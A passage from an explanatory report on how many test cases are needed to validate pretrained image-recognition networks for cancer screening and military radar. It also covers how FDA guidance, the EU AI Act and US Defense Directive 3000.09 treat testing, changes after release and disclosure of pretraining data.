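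Even 20,300 may be slightly too few, because the number of cases among them varies by chance and would fall short of 203 about half the time. The formula also assumes that the system does as well as expected. If its true sensitivity is 90%, the same margin requires 385 cases. The formula is also an approximation, and it is least accurate when sensitivity is near 0% or 100%. If the system finds 193 of 203 cancers, the Wilson interval, a more accurate method, gives a sensitivity between 91.2% and 97.3%.

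The 203 cases also have to be independent. A patient's two eyes tend to be diseased together, and a network that misses the disease in one is more likely to miss it in the other. If the correlation between a patient's two results is 0.5, the developer needs 1.5 times as many eyes, or about 305. Neighbouring CT slices are even more alike, so a test set of 10,000 slices may provide no more evidence than a hundred patients would.

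Measuring sensitivity within subgroups requires even more cases. If only 20 of the 203 cases are in women under 40 and the system finds 19 of them, its sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. To get the 3-point margin in each of four equal-sized groups, the developer would need about 812 cases among 81,200 people.

A developer can avoid most of the screening by taking 203 known cancers from an archive and adding 203 healthy patients. This gives a reasonable estimate of sensitivity if the archived cancers are no easier to detect than those seen in the clinic. However, it overstates the share of alarms that will be correct in screening. Suppose the system detects 193 of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In the balanced test, it raises about 20 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms are correct. Among 20,300 people at 1% prevalence, it raises the same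 193 correct alarms but about 2,010 false ones, so only about 9% are correct.

The number of positive cases also limits comparisons between networks. Suppose one network finds 193 of the 203 cancers and another finds 187, a lead of three percentage points. The comparison depends on the cancers that only one network found. If the first network alone found nine of these and the second alone found three, two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. A test with enough cancers to measure each network's sensitivity fairly well may therefore have too few to show which network is better.

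For a weapon, the aim is often to show that an error is very rare. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The testers need 299 correct answers in a row to show that the system mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian trucks for military ones, and 2,995 to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Four polarisations of one view of a truck don't count as four tests, and a perfect score in open fields is weak evidence of how well the system will identify trucks in a city.

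### What the FDA recommends for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic AI software before it goes on sale. Its most detailed advice on such software is a draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from, keep the two independent, and report results for relevant groups of patients as well as overall. These recommendations are not legal requirements. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for topics the agency will finish as resources allow.

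A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new submission before making a significant change to a released device. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes an alternative. In its original application, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. It can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, although some modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

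Such a plan could include retraining a network on images from a new scanner. Replacing an ImageNet backbone with DINOv3 would be harder to include, because the new network can make different mistakes even if its average score is the same, and the manufacturer would have to repeat nearly all the testing to find them.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is part of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, which covers much diagnostic software. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data to be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative of the people it will serve. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting of use, so a developer would find it hard to justify testing a system for a Portuguese hospital only on American X-rays. The Act does not specify how many outside hospitals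 must be included in testing or what minimum sensitivity a system must reach.

A substantial change after release requires a new assessment unless, as in the US, the developer planned and documented the change at the first assessment.

These rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It delayed the rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, including medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One aim of the delay was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). In the meantime, diagnostic software in Europe still has to meet the EU's medical device regulation.

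A developer has to know patients' ethnicity to test whether a network misses more cancers in one ethnic group, but EU privacy law treats that information as especially sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that one of the new law's amendments extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it has no bearing on a radar network in a European missile.

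### US rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select their own targets and "semi-autonomous" ones, in which software may find and identify possible targets but a person chooses which to attack. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so the same radar model would come under the directive in a missile's seeker but not on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if commanders used the drone's reports to choose targets.

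For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. This is harder than any of the radar benchmarks, where nobody is trying to hide or disguise the vehicles. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that the AI is as robust as its design requires. The directive sets no minimum accuracy or number of test cases, and it leaves thresholds for risk and reliability to one of the department's under secretaries.

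Another of its tests is whether engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new input data. Pretraining could help a weapon pass, because a pretrained backbone needs fewer images of a new vehicle. But ten labelled images per vehicle type were too few even for Inkawhich's radar-trained DINOv2.

After the initial operational testing of a weapon system, any further change to it requires more testing to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives machine learning as an example of what could cause such a change, so fine-tuning a fielded network on new radar images would probably require retesting. The military also has to monitor changes in the surroundings, the input data and the way people use the weapon.

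Most weapons that can attack without further human input also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. Weapons intended to operate only semi-autonomously are exempt from this review, but not from testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of military policy, so how much review a network receives can depend on how commanders intend to use it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

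These rules may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. The update was still pending in late July. The memorandum also directs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI while making sure it suits the intended use, which could bring more web-trained backbones into military systems.

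### Disclosing the pretraining source

None of these rules requires a developer to tell patients, doctors or the public which images a backbone was trained on, though the European and American medical rules do provide for disclosing this to officials.

The EU's requirement is stronger because it will be legally binding. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe any use of pretrained systems from other companies, and how the developer used or modified them. It also requires a general description of the training data and where they came from. A developer would have to record that a tumour detector started from DINOv3, but the text doesn't clearly require a description of the images Meta trained it on. The FDA's draft goes further on this point by recommending that the manufacturer name the pretraining dataset and explain how it obtained the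 model, but manufacturers have no legal duty to follow the draft.

The Department of Defense requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit data sources. Its directive does not mention pretraining, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on seeing the images used to pretrain a downloaded backbone.

The EU also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement probably doesn't apply to a backbone like DINOv3, because the European Commission's guidelines focus on models that generate text, images or video.

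Disclosure would be useful even if the finished system passes its tests. A hospital that knows two of its systems share public weights can plan for an attack that might fool both. Knowing which images were used for pretraining would also help rule out overlap with the test set. A manufacturer using DINOv3 can name the model but can't inspect its pretraining images, which are unpublished. The simplest solution is to test on scans made after Meta released the weights, since those scans cannot have been in the training data.

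### The cost of refusing pretrained weights

A regulator or hospital that rejects every network pretrained on photographs until a medical backbone is available could also harm patients. Matsoukas and colleagues found that ImageNet weights improved the grading of eye disease when they had only about 2,560 training images, and hospitals will have far fewer for many rare diseases.

Suppose doctors at a clinic that sees 100 cancers a year miss 20 of them, but would miss only 12 with a pretrained network's help. Waiting a year for a backbone trained on medical scans would then mean eight more missed cancers. This is a reason to use the pretrained network now only if someone has measured how many cancers doctors miss with its help, preferably at that clinic. Without that measurement, the network might just as well be increasing the number of missed cancers, for instance by reassuring doctors about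 tumours it has missed.

Setting aside cases for testing also leaves fewer for training. If a hospital with 300 confirmed cases of a rare cancer uses 203 to measure sensitivity, it has 97 left, which is very few for training a network from random weights. Moving 100 cases from testing to training would increase the margin of error on sensitivity from 3 percentage points to about 4.2. If pretraining on photographs lets a network learn enough from the 97 cases, the hospital can keep the other 203 to test whether the network is safe to use.
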